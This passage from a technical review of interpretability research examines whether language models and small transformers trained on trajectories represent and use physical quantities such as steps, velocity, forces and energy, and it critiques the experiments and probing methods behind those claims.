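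Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models and looked for natural ones in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on individual units being active outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on one grammar task, but only for an intervention they had optimised to succeed without the direction the model normally uses. Chowdhury and colleagues copied activations without such optimisation, so an unnatural route is probably not the main explanation for their result.

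Patching into another list with repeating steps would address most of these concerns. Suppose the second list ends at 310 after a step of 6, and its next step should be −3. Replacing the −3 at token 27 with the −8 from the first list should change the forecast from 307 to 302. This would also test the search, because the model would be using its own queries. In a further test, the second list could end with a step of 2. A model that searches for a matching step should then no longer find the replaced token, which followed a step of 6, but a model that attends a fixed distance back should still find it.

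### Attention heads and swapped keys

To find out where the model gets its information, Chowdhury and colleagues copied the output of one attention head at a time into the run on 100s, only at the final token. They multiplied each head's effect on the forecast by the attention it gave each token, weighted by the length of that token's value vector. The five highest-scoring tokens were 57, 33, 27, 55 and 25.

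Induction over differences would need four of these tokens. Tokens 55 and 57 are the last two numbers, which give the latest step. Token 25 is where the same step occurred earlier, and token 27 contains the step to add. The remaining token, 33, is the first number of the second half. Chowdhury and colleagues take its high score as a sign that the model recognises where the pattern restarts, but the token may attract attention because the jump of 20 before it is unusually large. The scores also cannot show which token supplied the useful information, because they divide a head's whole effect among the tokens it attends to.

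In the last experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues swapped the keys of tokens 25 and 27 and left the values in place. Attention directed at token 27 should then retrieve the step at token 25, which is 6, and change the forecast from 442 to 456. The probability of 456 rose and that of 442 fell, but 442 remained more probable. They conclude that the model relies more on the steps than on their positions.

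The experiment can't separate these two influences, because swapping the keys disturbs both. Llama encodes position by rotating queries and keys, but a key also contains the information an induction head would use to recognise a matching step. The prediction of 456 is also ambiguous, because the step at token 25 is by design the same as the latest step in the list. A model that could no longer find the right step and just repeated the latest one would also predict 456. Swapping token 27 with a different token, such as 19, would avoid this second problem.

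Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that 442 persisted because the value at token 27 records which step it follows. A simpler explanation is that the model may have read the −8 before the layer where the swap began, or found a copy of it at another token.

### Adding a constant learned from examples

Two studies from 2025 found similar mechanisms in simpler tasks, with better controls. In *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, Hu, Yin and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-instruct five examples such as 5→8 and 20→23, followed by a new number. The model had to infer the constant and add it to the new number. Three of its 1,024 attention heads, in layers 13 and 15, carried most of the information about the constant. When Hu and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with their averages over all constants, accuracy fell from 87% to 43%. Doing the same to 20 random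 sets of three other important heads almost never affected accuracy.

They also added the heads' outputs for a particular constant, together with the average outputs of 30 other heads, to a prompt without examples. The model then added that constant in 79% of cases. When a prompt's examples used different constants, the heads extracted each example's own difference. This resembles the first step of the proposed mechanism, and it occurs in a closely related model at a similar depth.

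The heads represent the constant in six dimensions. Four encode its last digit, with waves that repeat every 2, 5 or 10, and two encode its approximate size. Like the wave codes for whole numbers, this representation is easy to miss in a search for single activations that correlate with the constant.

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave Gemma-2 9B false sums such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, which the model should continue with 3+3=7. One group of attention heads detects that each answer is one higher than expected, and a second group retrieves this "+1" for the new sum. When they replaced the outputs of six heads in the second group with those from a prompt of correct sums, the model's accuracy on the false sums fell from 86% to zero, and it gave the ordinary answer every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect. They found the same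 groups in Llama-3 8B. They describe the mechanism as induction over a function, whereas an ordinary induction head copies a constant.

The addition step also appears to be general. In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), copying activations from questions such as "What is six months after August?" into prompts for ordinary sums made Llama 3.1-8B print the matching sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. August is the eighth month, so the matching sum for this question is 8 + 6 = 14.

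### From repeating steps to velocity

Llama can thus compute and use differences in lists unrelated to motion, which supports the generic account of first differences over the physical one.

Forecasting a mass on a spring also requires more than retrieving an old step. In thousandths of a metre, the mass released from 1.000 in the earlier example takes steps of −5, −15, −25, −34, −43 and −53. Every step is new, so for most of the first swing the model has no suitable step to retrieve. With a longer prompt, a single matching step isn't enough to determine the next one. As the mass speeds up towards the centre, −43 is followed by −53, but as it slows down on the other side, −47 is followed by −38. The lists that Chowdhury and colleagues used avoid this problem because each step occurs only once in the first half.

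A model could resolve the ambiguity by matching two consecutive steps. Or it could forecast how the steps change, either by continuing the second differences (the differences between successive steps) or by using the spring's recurrence, in which each new step is the last one minus about 0.01 times the displacement. Chowdhury and colleagues tested neither calculation.

Adjusting a step to the current state may be harder for a language model than retrieving one. Ye and colleagues also gave Gemma-2 two-digit sums in base 8, which the model can solve by correcting the base-10 sum when a digit carries. Even after 32 examples, it failed to correct more than 80% of the sums that needed it.

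A small extension of the repeating lists would test second differences. For example, the steps could be 2, 5, 4, 8 in the first half and 13, 16, 15 in the second. No step recurs, but the changes between steps do (3, −1, 4), so the next step should be 19. If a model solved such lists, and patching showed that it retrieved the change of 4, it would be using a counterpart of acceleration. But it would still be retrieving that change from the prompt, whereas a spring's acceleration follows from its displacement.

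The results for Llama don't necessarily conflict with those for Qwen3, where Song and colleagues found no single activations that correlated strongly with the third mass's velocity in valid forecasts. Chowdhury and colleagues used probes, which don't need any single activation to follow the step closely. They also read the step at the number where it occurred, while Song and colleagues read Qwen3's activations only after the prompt had moved on to the next positions of the other two masses. A comparable test in Qwen3 would be to train a probe at the last digit of the third mass's previous position and then patch what it finds.

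## Small transformers trained only on trajectories

A small transformer trained only on simulated trajectories is easier to study than Qwen3 or Llama, because nobody can list every method for continuing numbers that those models might have learned from text. The small transformer's training data contain one kind of motion, so a researcher can list the plausible methods before examining its activations.

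Such experiments show what the transformer architecture can compute and how well a test detects the method a model uses. Both lessons apply to models trained on text, but those models may use different methods. A small model can learn the form of the law governing the trajectories during training, then use the prompt only to find each system's parameters, such as the frequency. Qwen3 had no such training. Many of the small models also receive each reading as a continuous value, sometimes with the velocity, while Qwen3 has to assemble a reading from digits.

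### Three candidate methods for one spring

Kantamneni and colleagues trained 25 transformers on 5,000 simulated trajectories of a frictionless mass on a spring. Each trajectory listed the mass's displacement and velocity at 65 time steps. The models had one to five layers, activation vectors of 2 to 32 numbers, one attention head per layer and no normalisation. The frequency, starting state and time step varied between trajectories, and the time step could be as long as a full period.

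The candidates were the three numerical methods introduced at the start. With $s_n$ for the pair of displacement and velocity at step $n$, and $A$ for the matrix that turns this state into its rate of change, the linear multistep method is

$$s_{n+1} = \sum_{j=0}^{k}\alpha_j\, s_{n-j} + \sum_{j=-1}^{k}\beta_j\, A\Delta t\, s_{n-j}.$$

The $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ are fixed numbers that define the method and do not depend on the spring. The matrix exponential is the limit of the Taylor expansion when the number of terms grows without end:

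$$s_{n+1} = \sum_{j=0}^{k}\frac{(A\Delta t)^j}{j!}\, s_n, \qquad s_{n+1} = e^{A\Delta t}\, s_n .$$

For a frictionless spring, the last matrix is

$$e^{A\Delta t} = \begin{pmatrix}\cos\omega\Delta t & \tfrac{1}{\omega}\sin\omega\Delta t\\ -\omega\sin\omega\Delta t & \cos\omega\Delta t\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix exponential and the Taylor expansion give clearly different predictions when the time step is long. For example, if a mass starts from rest at a displacement of 1 and the step is half a period, its next displacement is −1. The matrix exponential gives exactly −1, but a third-order Taylor expansion gives $1-\pi^2/2 \approx -3.93$.

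Kantamneni and colleagues call the matrix that a method needs its intermediate, and say that a model uses the method if it meets four criteria:

1. A probe can recover the intermediate from the activations.
2. Models that encode the intermediate better also forecast better.
3. The intermediate explains nearly all the variation in some activation vector.
4. Changing the intermediate in the activations changes the forecast predictably.

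The researchers developed the criteria on a simpler task, finding $y = wx$ from examples, where the intermediate is the slope $w$. The fourth criterion was hard to meet even on this task, which has only one unknown number. Setting the represented slope to 0.5 worked fully in only 4 of 25 models, worked partly in 5 and failed in 16. Some of the partly successful models encoded the square of the slope and produced slopes of both 0.5 and −0.5.

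For the spring, the matrix exponential scored best on every criterion:

| Measure | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best recovery by a probe ($R^2$) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation between encoding and forecast accuracy | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Largest share of an activation vector's variance explained | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Models that beat guessing after the replacement | 11 of 25 | 11 of 25 | 18 of 25 |

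For the last row, Kantamneni and colleagues replaced an activation vector with a reconstruction made only from the intermediate. "Guessing" means always predicting the average of the data, which is easy to beat. But the errors after replacement were about ten times smaller for the matrix exponential than for the other two methods.

In a second intervention, which is closer to an ideal test, the researchers changed the time step or the frequency, calculated the new matrix, inserted the corresponding activations, and checked whether the model forecast as if the spring had changed. The matrix exponential method again did best, even in the model whose activations fitted the other two methods best.

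The other two methods may score moderately only because the models use the matrix exponential. When Kantamneni and colleagues generated artificial activations from the matrix exponential alone, the other two intermediates scored about as well on the first and third criteria as they did in the real models. The three matrices are mathematically related, so a probe for one partly detects another.

### What the winning method requires

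A model that uses the matrix exponential method multiplies the latest state by a 2×2 matrix. Despite the method's name, the model does not have to calculate an exponential or use the frequency and the time step. Three consecutive states are normally enough to find the matrix by linear regression of each state on the one before. Of the three candidate methods, a generic regression would therefore produce this one.

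The list also leaves out the two-step recurrence, whose single coefficient $2\cos\omega\Delta t$ is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. A model that used the recurrence could meet the third and fourth criteria, because a reconstruction from the whole matrix would include this coefficient, but it should do worse on the first. In the training data $\omega\Delta t$ is spread evenly over a full circle, so the sign of the sine is independent of the cosine. A linear probe given only the coefficient would recover the two diagonal entries perfectly and the other two not at all, for an average $R^2$ of 0.5. The reported 0.84 is well above that, so at least the best models encode more than the recurrence needs.

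None of the candidates uses energy. The experiment also can't show whether a transformer computes velocity from displacements, because the model receives velocity as input.

The evidence is much weaker for springs with friction. For springs that oscillate while their motion dies away, the best probe recovered the matrix exponential with an $R^2$ of 0.54, compared with 0.51 for the multistep matrix. The matrix exponential explained at most 16% of the variance in any activation vector, and all three methods together explained less than a quarter. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that the models may use a method other than these three, since the shorter time steps in this experiment make approximate methods more accurate. A decaying motion also needs less precision as it approaches zero, and friction adds varying entries to the matrices, which makes them harder to encode.

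Models trained only on these decaying oscillations could also forecast springs with so much friction that they return to rest without oscillating. The formula for the oscillating springs contains sines and cosines, while the formula for the others contains only exponentials. Regressing each state on the previous one works for both, because in each motion a constant matrix maps one state to the next. The transfer is therefore good evidence against a memorised formula, but this generic rule explains it at least as well as physical insight does.

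### From displacements alone

Song and colleagues' revised Qwen3 task included no velocities, so small models that see only displacements are a closer comparison. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems*, Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025) trained a single attention head to predict the next displacement of a lightly damped spring from the last two. They removed the feed-forward network and the residual connection, so the prediction had to come from attention alone.

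An attention head multiplies past values by positive weights that add up to 1, and can then multiply the result by any number, so all its effective weights have the same sign. The head forecast well with a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre and 25 readings a second, where the recurrence requires weights of roughly −0.4 and −1. It failed with a stiffness of 500, where the required weights are about 1.2 and −1. Without strong friction, forecasting a spring requires weights of opposite sign whenever there are more than four readings per oscillation, as there are in all the numerical examples in earlier sections.

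This limit doesn't apply to ordinary language models. Two heads solved the problem by contributing with opposite signs, and in principle a residual connection would also work, because it passes the latest reading on separately. But ordinary models still need at least two routes through the network to subtract one reading from another, so researchers can look for these routes in Qwen3.

Duthé and colleagues also tested two coupled masses, with one spring attached to a wall. When the model received both displacements, three time steps were enough to reproduce both vibration frequencies. When it received only the first mass's displacement, it needed four, the number expected mathematically for two vibrations without drift. The longer history made up for the missing displacement, but there was no sign that the model reconstructed the second mass's position.

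Models trained on such tasks may find only approximate versions of the exact methods. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) reports that transformers trained to solve differential equations from examples in the prompt did not become more precise when made up to twice as deep, and that they did badly when the equation's parameters or the starting conditions came from outside the training range. One of the better spring models of Kantamneni and colleagues had a mean squared error of 0.00035, or a typical miss of about 0.02, on data without noise, where an exact regression would have made practically no error. The claim that a model "uses the matrix exponential" should therefore be taken to mean that it encodes something close to the right matrix.

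### Forecasting a system absent from training

A language model has to forecast systems it was never trained on. Bao, Lai and Gilpin (2026), in *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context*, reproduced this situation on a small scale. They sorted readings into bins that served as tokens and trained each two-layer transformer on one coordinate of a single system. Each model then forecast a different system from its prompt alone. Across 100 pairs of systems, the models did better than simple baselines such as predicting the average.

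The researchers considered two explanations. The model could estimate rates of change and use them to calculate the next value, as the multistep and Taylor methods do. Or it could estimate a transfer operator, which describes how likely the system is to move from each region of its possible states to each other region. To apply this operator to a single series, the model would use several consecutive readings to represent the hidden state, a technique known as delay embedding.

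Bao and colleagues favour the transfer operator. When the unseen system had more dimensions, the model's predictions depended on more past readings, as delay embedding requires. The error in the model's long-run distribution fell roughly in inverse proportion to the context length, as it would for a method that counts transitions. The transition probabilities implied by the forecasts had nearly the same main timescales as the true system.

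The last result is weak evidence about mechanism, since any accurate forecaster's predictions imply nearly correct transition probabilities, however it computes them. The dependence on dimension is more informative, because the model had to adjust to a property that can't be determined from a single reading. But most of the evidence comes from outputs and attention patterns, and Bao and colleagues did not alter the activations to test whether the forecasts changed accordingly. If their account is right, these models do more than copy a matching stretch of the prompt, but the method would work equally well on a series with no physics behind it.

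### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

Planets are a harder test than springs because gravity is nonlinear. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. The data contained the positions of the planets and the sun, with each coordinate sorted into one of 7,000 bins. The model's forecasts had an $R^2$ above 0.9999 and were much more accurate than repeating the last position.

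Vafa and colleagues tested whether the model had learned Newtonian mechanics, in which masses, relative positions and relative velocities determine all later motion. They studied how the model generalises after training on a small dataset for a new task. They chose this over probing the activations on the grounds that a probe cannot show which of the many decodable quantities a model uses. Many functions fit a small dataset, so the one the model learns shows which inputs it treats as alike. They call this method an inductive bias probe, where inductive bias means a learner's tendency to learn some functions over others.

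For the orbits, the procedure has four steps:

1. Create 100 small datasets of 100 examples, each of which pairs a trajectory with some linear function of its true state.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each dataset, which means continuing its training and changing its weights.
3. Take two new trajectories $x_i$ and $x_j$, and measure how similar the copies' predictions $\hat m_D$ for them are, averaged over the datasets $D$:

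$$\hat I(x_i,x_j) = -\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[(\hat m_D(x_i)-\hat m_D(x_j))^2\big].$$

4. Compare this with the same measure $I^*$ for an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state as its input.

Pairs that were similar for the oracle were not equally similar for the transformer, although they should have been if it generalised from the Newtonian state. The fine-tuned models often made similar predictions for very different states, and their predictions often differed when the states were nearly identical.

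This is a stricter test than decodability. The oracle receives only the few relevant numbers, while the transformer has to find them among 768 activations using only 100 examples. A model could encode the full state and use it to forecast orbits, yet still fail this test.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Its predictions for our own solar system were poor when it was trained on 1% of the true forces. They repeated the test on 10,000 simulated systems and used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, to summarise the predicted strength of the force. It produced a different formula for each of five samples of systems, and none was close to Newton's law, $F \propto m_1m_2/r^2$. An oracle that looked up the two most similar true states gave the right law every time.

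The five formulas are evidence that the transformer's predictions followed no simple law. They are weaker evidence for Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that the transformer behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. One of the formulas is $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. If $m_1$ is the planet's mass, which was at most a thousandth of the sun's, this expression changes by less than one part in 100,000 over the whole range, so the program had in effect found a constant.

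As with masses on springs, positions do not determine the overall scale of the force, because a light and a heavy planet can follow the same orbit. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by adding two correct forces from every test orbit to the training data. In a separate check, they simulated pairs of bodies with masses from the same range, so that the masses should be possible to infer from the motion of both bodies. The model did no better, and the formula was $F \propto m_1/e^{r}$.

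### The same task for language models

Vafa and colleagues gave a similar task to three 2025 language models (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each prompt contained 450 positions of a planet and the force at 10 of them, and the models had to predict the other 440 forces. The researchers told the models that the planet orbits a sun at the origin, but called the forces only "outcomes". Across five solar systems, most predictions were poor, and symbolic regression again failed to find Newton's law.

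The task is easy for anyone who guesses that the outcomes are forces, because for one planet the force times the squared distance is constant. In the printed prompt, a planet at (−26.06, −7.01) has the outcome 0.00002908, and the product is 0.0212. A second labelled point also gives 0.0212. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is 656.5, so the answer should be about 0.0000323. The models had learned Newton's law from their training text, so they failed because they did not identify it as the law that applied.

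This result is out of date as a measure of ability, and it covers only five systems. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) lets newer models run experiments in simulated worlds and then write down the law they find. In one example, Claude Opus 4.7 had 16 rounds of experiments in a gravity world and proposed an attraction proportional to $1/r$, which it explained as the two-dimensional counterpart of Newton's law. Reasoning in words and choosing experiments is quite different from continuing a list of numbers, so neither result shows what a model's activations contain during a plain forecast.

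### Smooth inputs and a short memory

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied that the orbit model failed because of how Vafa and colleagues had set it up. They identified three properties, none specific to gravity, that a transformer needs before it will represent forces.

The first is a smooth representation of space. With 7,000 bins per coordinate, two neighbouring positions start out as unrelated tokens, and the model has to learn from data that they are close. In the trained orbit model, a linear probe recovered a token's coordinate with an $R^2$ of only about 0.86, and positions on a circle fell into four blurred clusters. In experiments with sine waves, the unexplained part followed

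$$1-R^2 \approx 0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33},$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens and $V$ the number of bins. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Using continuous coordinates avoids the problem.

The weakness of continuous forecasts is that small errors build up until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training so the model learned to recover from errors. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better forecasts than bins at every training set size they tried.

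The last property is a short memory. Newton's law determines the next position from the current and previous ones, so Liu and colleagues trained a model with a context of only two positions. A linear probe recovered the force from its activations with an $R^2$ of about 0.999. With a context of 100 positions, the $R^2$ for force was about 0.9, but probes recovered the size, shape and direction of the elliptical orbit with an $R^2$ of about 0.998. They call the first model Newtonian and the second Keplerian, after Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses. The Keplerian model forecast more accurately because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise.

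These experiments show that context length changes what a probe can find. The claim about Newton is less secure. In Liu and colleagues' data the sun always has the same mass, so the force depends only on the planet's position, and a model given two positions has little else left to compute. In Vafa and colleagues' data the sun's mass varied tenfold, and a forecaster would need at least three positions to infer it. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes alone. They did not alter the represented force to test whether the predicted orbit changed accordingly, and they report no comparison with an untrained network.

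The Keplerian model, which Liu and colleagues treat as the less physical one, is the more interesting one for studying energy. An orbit's energy per unit of planetary mass is $-GM/2a$, where $G$ is the gravitational constant, $M$ the sun's mass and $a$ half the length of the ellipse. Over the range of orbits they used, $a$ and this energy have a correlation of 0.94. A model that only fits curves would therefore represent a quantity that tracks energy closely. Qwen3 also reads long prompts, and fitting the vibrations of a spring chain in a similar way could produce activations that track energy even if the model never computes forces.

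### Whether fine-tuning damages what it tests

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, make a different objection. They argue that the orbit model did encode the force, and that fine-tuning destroyed this information before anyone could measure it. They trained a model of the same size on orbits and compared fine-tuning with a linear probe that left the weights unchanged. On 50 test sets outside the training range, the correlations with the true force were:

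| Method | Correlation with the force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the unchanged model | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 0.05 |

Internò and colleagues also found that fine-tuning mostly changed the deeper layers, where the activations' best correlations with speed and with distance from the sun fell by about 0.15, while those with mass stayed the same. The fine-tuning data contained only one solar mass, and they suggest that training on such narrow data did not require the model to keep its more general knowledge.

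Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. In a simulation of an exploding star, no tested network forecast well, and linear probes for internal energy had correlations of about 0.2 at best. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, presumably because the network learned the energy from the new data.

These results are a good reason not to assume that a fine-tuned model shows what the original contained, but they are weaker evidence that the original had learned Newton's law. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an $R^2$ of at most 0.83, and the probe's correlation on Venus was only about 0.4. Symbolic regression on the probe's output found a formula with a $1/r^2$ term, but the term is added to a residual expression, not multiplied by the masses. The control on raw positions is also too easy to beat, because no linear function of the coordinates can reproduce an inverse-square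 force. An untrained transformer would be a fairer comparison.

The comparison with fine-tuning is also uneven. The probe was trained on 10,000 trajectories, while the fine-tuned model was trained on the narrow data with a single solar mass. Internò and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.001 for adapting the model, five times the rate Vafa and colleagues chose for their force vectors and twice the highest they tried. A higher rate changes the weights more, which could have caused some of the damage.

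Narrow data also can't fully explain the original result. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned their model on thousands of simulated systems in which the sun's mass varied as widely as in the original training, the predicted forces still followed no recognisable law. Fitting a linear probe to the same examples, with the model's weights unchanged, would show whether the fine-tuning or the model caused the failure.

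## Physical quantities that can be decoded but are not used

The dispute over the orbit models is about what they encode. Even if their activations encode the gravitational force, their forecasts may not depend on it. Liao and Cao directly tested whether forecasts depend on the encoding of energy and other conserved quantities, mostly in small networks they had trained to predict the next state of a simulated system.

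### The interchange test, step by step

The test is the interchange introduced at the start of this reference. A linear probe gives a direction $\hat u$ for energy, and the researcher replaces the component of a target state's activation vector along $\hat u$ with that of a donor state. Liao and Cao fit the probe at the hidden layer where energy is easiest to decode. They then run the network, with its weights frozen, for only one step, because over many steps its errors would build up and mix with the effect of the edit. Their measure, $\tau$, is the correlation over many pairs between the change in a number read off the output and the difference in energy between donor and target.

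For example, suppose the activation vector has two numbers, $\hat u$ is (0.6, 0.8), and the component along $\hat u$ equals the energy in joules. A target of (1.0, 0.5) then encodes 1.0 joule, and a donor of (2.0, 1.0) encodes 2.0. Overwriting the target's energy with the donor's adds 1.0 along $\hat u$ and changes the target to (1.6, 1.3). If the later layers compute $0.8h_1 - 0.6h_2$, the output stays at 0.5, so energy can be decoded but has no effect on the output. If they compute $h_1 + h_2$, the output rises from 1.5 to 2.9, and over many pairs $\tau$ is 1.

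### Decodable energy with no effect on the next state

Liao and Cao applied the same edit with two readouts. One was a coordinate of the network's own next-state prediction, and the other was the output of a small additional network, or head, that they trained to compute the conserved quantity from the frozen activations. For the pendulum, they added a third readout, the highest angle it will reach, which depends only on its energy.

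| System and network | Quantity | Decodable ($R^2$) | $\tau$, next state | $\tau$, readout that needs the quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, feed-forward network | Energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | +0.97 |
| Pendulum, recurrent network | Energy | 0.98 | +0.02 | +0.79 |
| Pendulum, transformer | Energy | 0.98 | +0.02 | +0.70 |
| Electrical oscillator | Energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | +0.31 |
| Body attracted to a centre | Angular momentum | 0.99 | +0.02 | +1.00 |
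| Poseidon-B, fluid flow | Kinetic energy | 0.92 | +0.06 | +0.85 |

The feed-forward network received the pendulum's angle and angular velocity, which fully determine its next state, so predicting that state did not require the energy. The recurrent network and the transformer took a short history of states as input, which makes them somewhat closer to a language model. All the networks except Poseidon-B had fewer than 100,000 parameters.

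Poseidon-B is a 158-million-parameter model that other researchers had trained on simulations of fluid flow. Its result was measured at the deepest level of its encoder, using 512 fluid-flow trajectories. Poseidon-B is a U-Net, so it has side connections that carry information around this level, and the later layers may have received the relevant information through them. At a later layer, overwriting kinetic energy again had no consistent effect ($\tau = -0.04$), while overwriting the sum of one velocity component over the whole field did ($\tau = +0.36$).

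For a wave on a 32-point grid, a network trained to predict the next state hardly encoded the energy, with an $R^2$ of 0.13, while a network trained to output the energy encoded it with an $R^2$ of 0.99. Liao and Cao list the wave among the systems where energy is decodable but unused, but the 0.99 in that list seems to come from the network trained on energy. The wave is therefore a case where a network did not form a representation it didn't need.

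A last experiment used twelve models trained on a task with a misleading shortcut. The relevant quantity could be decoded from all twelve with an $R^2$ of 1.00. On data unlike the training data, the six models that relied on the shortcut had an accuracy of 0.14, while the six that used the quantity had an accuracy of 1.00. The difference between the two $\tau$ values correlated with this accuracy at +0.97. But the models formed two groups, one with a difference of about −0.13 and the other about +0.66, and any measure that separates two such groups will correlate almost perfectly with their accuracy. The experiment is good evidence that the test can distinguish a used quantity from an unused one, but not that it predicts finer differences between models.

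### Why the zeros are weaker than they look

A $\tau$ of zero is hard to interpret because the next-state readout is a single coordinate with a sign, such as angular velocity. For example, the 1 kg mass on its spring crosses the centre at either +1 or −1 metre per second when its energy is 0.5 joules. If a network used energy correctly, raising the energy to 2 joules should change these velocities to +2 and −2. The energy increases by 1.5 joules in both cases, but the velocity changes by +1 in one and −1 in the other. Over many states with both directions equally common, $\tau$ would be zero even though the network used energy correctly.

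Liao and Cao's rule is that the next-state test will find an effect when the quantity is roughly a weighted sum of the output coordinates. Energy depends on the square of the velocity, so the rule predicts a null result for energy. They write that the next-state verdict measures "how much the invariant already leaks into the output coordinates", not whether it is useful. The slope they also report has the same weakness, because positive and negative effects cancel in it too. A better readout would be the energy of the predicted state, which should follow the donor's energy whichever way the pendulum is moving.

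Their test of the rule used the total momentum of two masses on a spring, which is a plain sum of the velocities in the output. Overwriting it strongly changed the next-state prediction, but in the opposite direction. They give $\tau$ as −1.02 in one place, which is impossible for a correlation, and as −0.69 in another. When the output was instead a curved function of momentum, $\tau$ was +0.60. They say this changed only the algebra of the output, but the second network also had a different task, reporting the momentum.

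A similar objection applies to the high values in the last column of the table. A head trained to output energy must depend on the direction that encodes energy. Liao and Cao reply that the activations, the probe and the edit are identical in the two tests, so the difference must come from what the objective rewards and not from the representation. This is a fair answer to the objection that the two results are the same fact described twice. But the head is a new network, so its behaviour doesn't show how the original network makes predictions. The head is mainly useful as a positive control, because it shows that the edit changes the represented energy enough to affect a computation that needs it.

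The positive control is sometimes weak. A more conservative estimate of $\tau$ lowers the pendulum's value from +0.97 to +0.17. Redundancy is one likely reason. In networks trained to output the pendulum's energy, $\tau$ was +0.70 with 16 hidden units but +0.19 with 64, although energy was equally decodable from both. The larger network apparently stored more copies of the energy than a single overwrite could reach, and Liao and Cao acknowledge that their positive results are therefore lower bounds. Redundancy could also make the test miss a real effect, especially in a model as wide as Qwen3-14B. Liao and Cao repeated the pendulum's next-state test, overwriting up to 16 directions together, and again found no effect, but that test also averages over both directions of motion.

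The study shows convincingly that a high $R^2$ is not evidence that a network uses the decoded quantity. Because none of these networks learned from text, the study cannot show that a language model does not use its representation of energy.

### When the probe is at fault

A null result can also come from a badly fitted probe. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, ran the same interchange on a text-trained model, Llama-2-7B, with people's birth years as the quantity. The model completed sentences saying that a person was born in "19…", and the edit replaced the birth-year component of that person's activation with a second person's. They measured the squared difference between the decade the model predicted and the second person's birth decade. The average was 13.7 both without an edit and with an edit along the direction from an ordinary least-squares probe. Adding a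 ridge penalty, which discourages large weights, to the probe's fit lowered the average to 7.1, close to the 6.4 for a direction optimised on the interventions themselves.

The reason is visible in the formula for the probe's weight on each independent direction of variation,

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n},$$

where cov is the covariance between that direction and the target quantity, $\sigma^2$ the direction's variance, $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty and $n$ the number of examples. Suppose that a direction the model uses has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1, and that an irrelevant one has a variance of 0.0001 and, by chance, a covariance of 0.0001. Without a penalty their weights are 0.25 and 1, so the irrelevant direction dominates the probe. With $\lambda = 10{,}000$ and 8,000 examples, as in the Llama experiment, they are 0.19 and 0.00008.

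Checking the probe on new data doesn't always reveal the problem. In a small transformer trained on sequences of random symbols, the least-squares probe was more accurate than the ridge probe on held-out data but had almost no effect when Emneby and colleagues used it to steer the output. They recommend choosing the ridge penalty by its effect on interventions. Liao and Cao used a ridge penalty, but the procedure they describe selects it for decoding accuracy.

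Choosing the layer by decoding accuracy has a similar risk, because the layer where a probe works best may come after the one where the model uses the information. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the count was only weakly decodable from the object tokens, yet changing those tokens changed the answer. In the last layers, the count was easy to decode from the same tokens, but changing them no longer affected the answer.

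Text-trained models also contain decodable directions that have little effect on their answers. When Tiwari and colleagues removed features that aligned with their truth probe but were not important to Gemma's output, they mainly changed the probe's readings.

### Edits that do change physical forecasts

Other experiments have changed physical features inside a model and improved or redirected its forecast. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (Bao, 2026) studied DreamerV3, a model that learns to predict video, trained on a swinging pendulum without any physical labels. The paper searched for a conserved quantity without using the true energy, by looking for a polynomial of 12 combined activations that stays constant within a trajectory but differs between trajectories. In three separately trained models, the resulting quantity had a correlation of about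 0.97 with energy. Models trained on a pendulum with friction contained no comparable quantity. However, the same search produced correlations with energy of up to 0.908 in untrained models, which is a reason for caution.

When the model predicted many frames without seeing new ones, the quantity $C$ drifted from its starting value $C_0$. Bao corrected the activations $z$ at each step,

$$z \leftarrow z - \alpha\,\big(C(z)-C_0\big)\,\frac{\nabla C(z)}{\lVert\nabla C(z)\rVert^2},$$

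where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Over 50 steps, the error in the predicted frames fell by 2.9%, 3.3% and 3.5% in the three models. Holding random polynomials constant instead typically raised it by about half. In one of the three models, however, 3 of 20 random polynomials did better than the energy-like one, and the best reduced the error by 21.9%. Bao also fitted the quantity on the same trajectories used to measure the improvement.

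This result is compatible with a network that never uses energy as a separate quantity. $C$ is a function of activations that also encode the pendulum's angle and velocity, so pulling $C$ back to its starting value also changes the encoded angle and velocity. Correcting these would improve the predictions even of a network that uses only angle and velocity.

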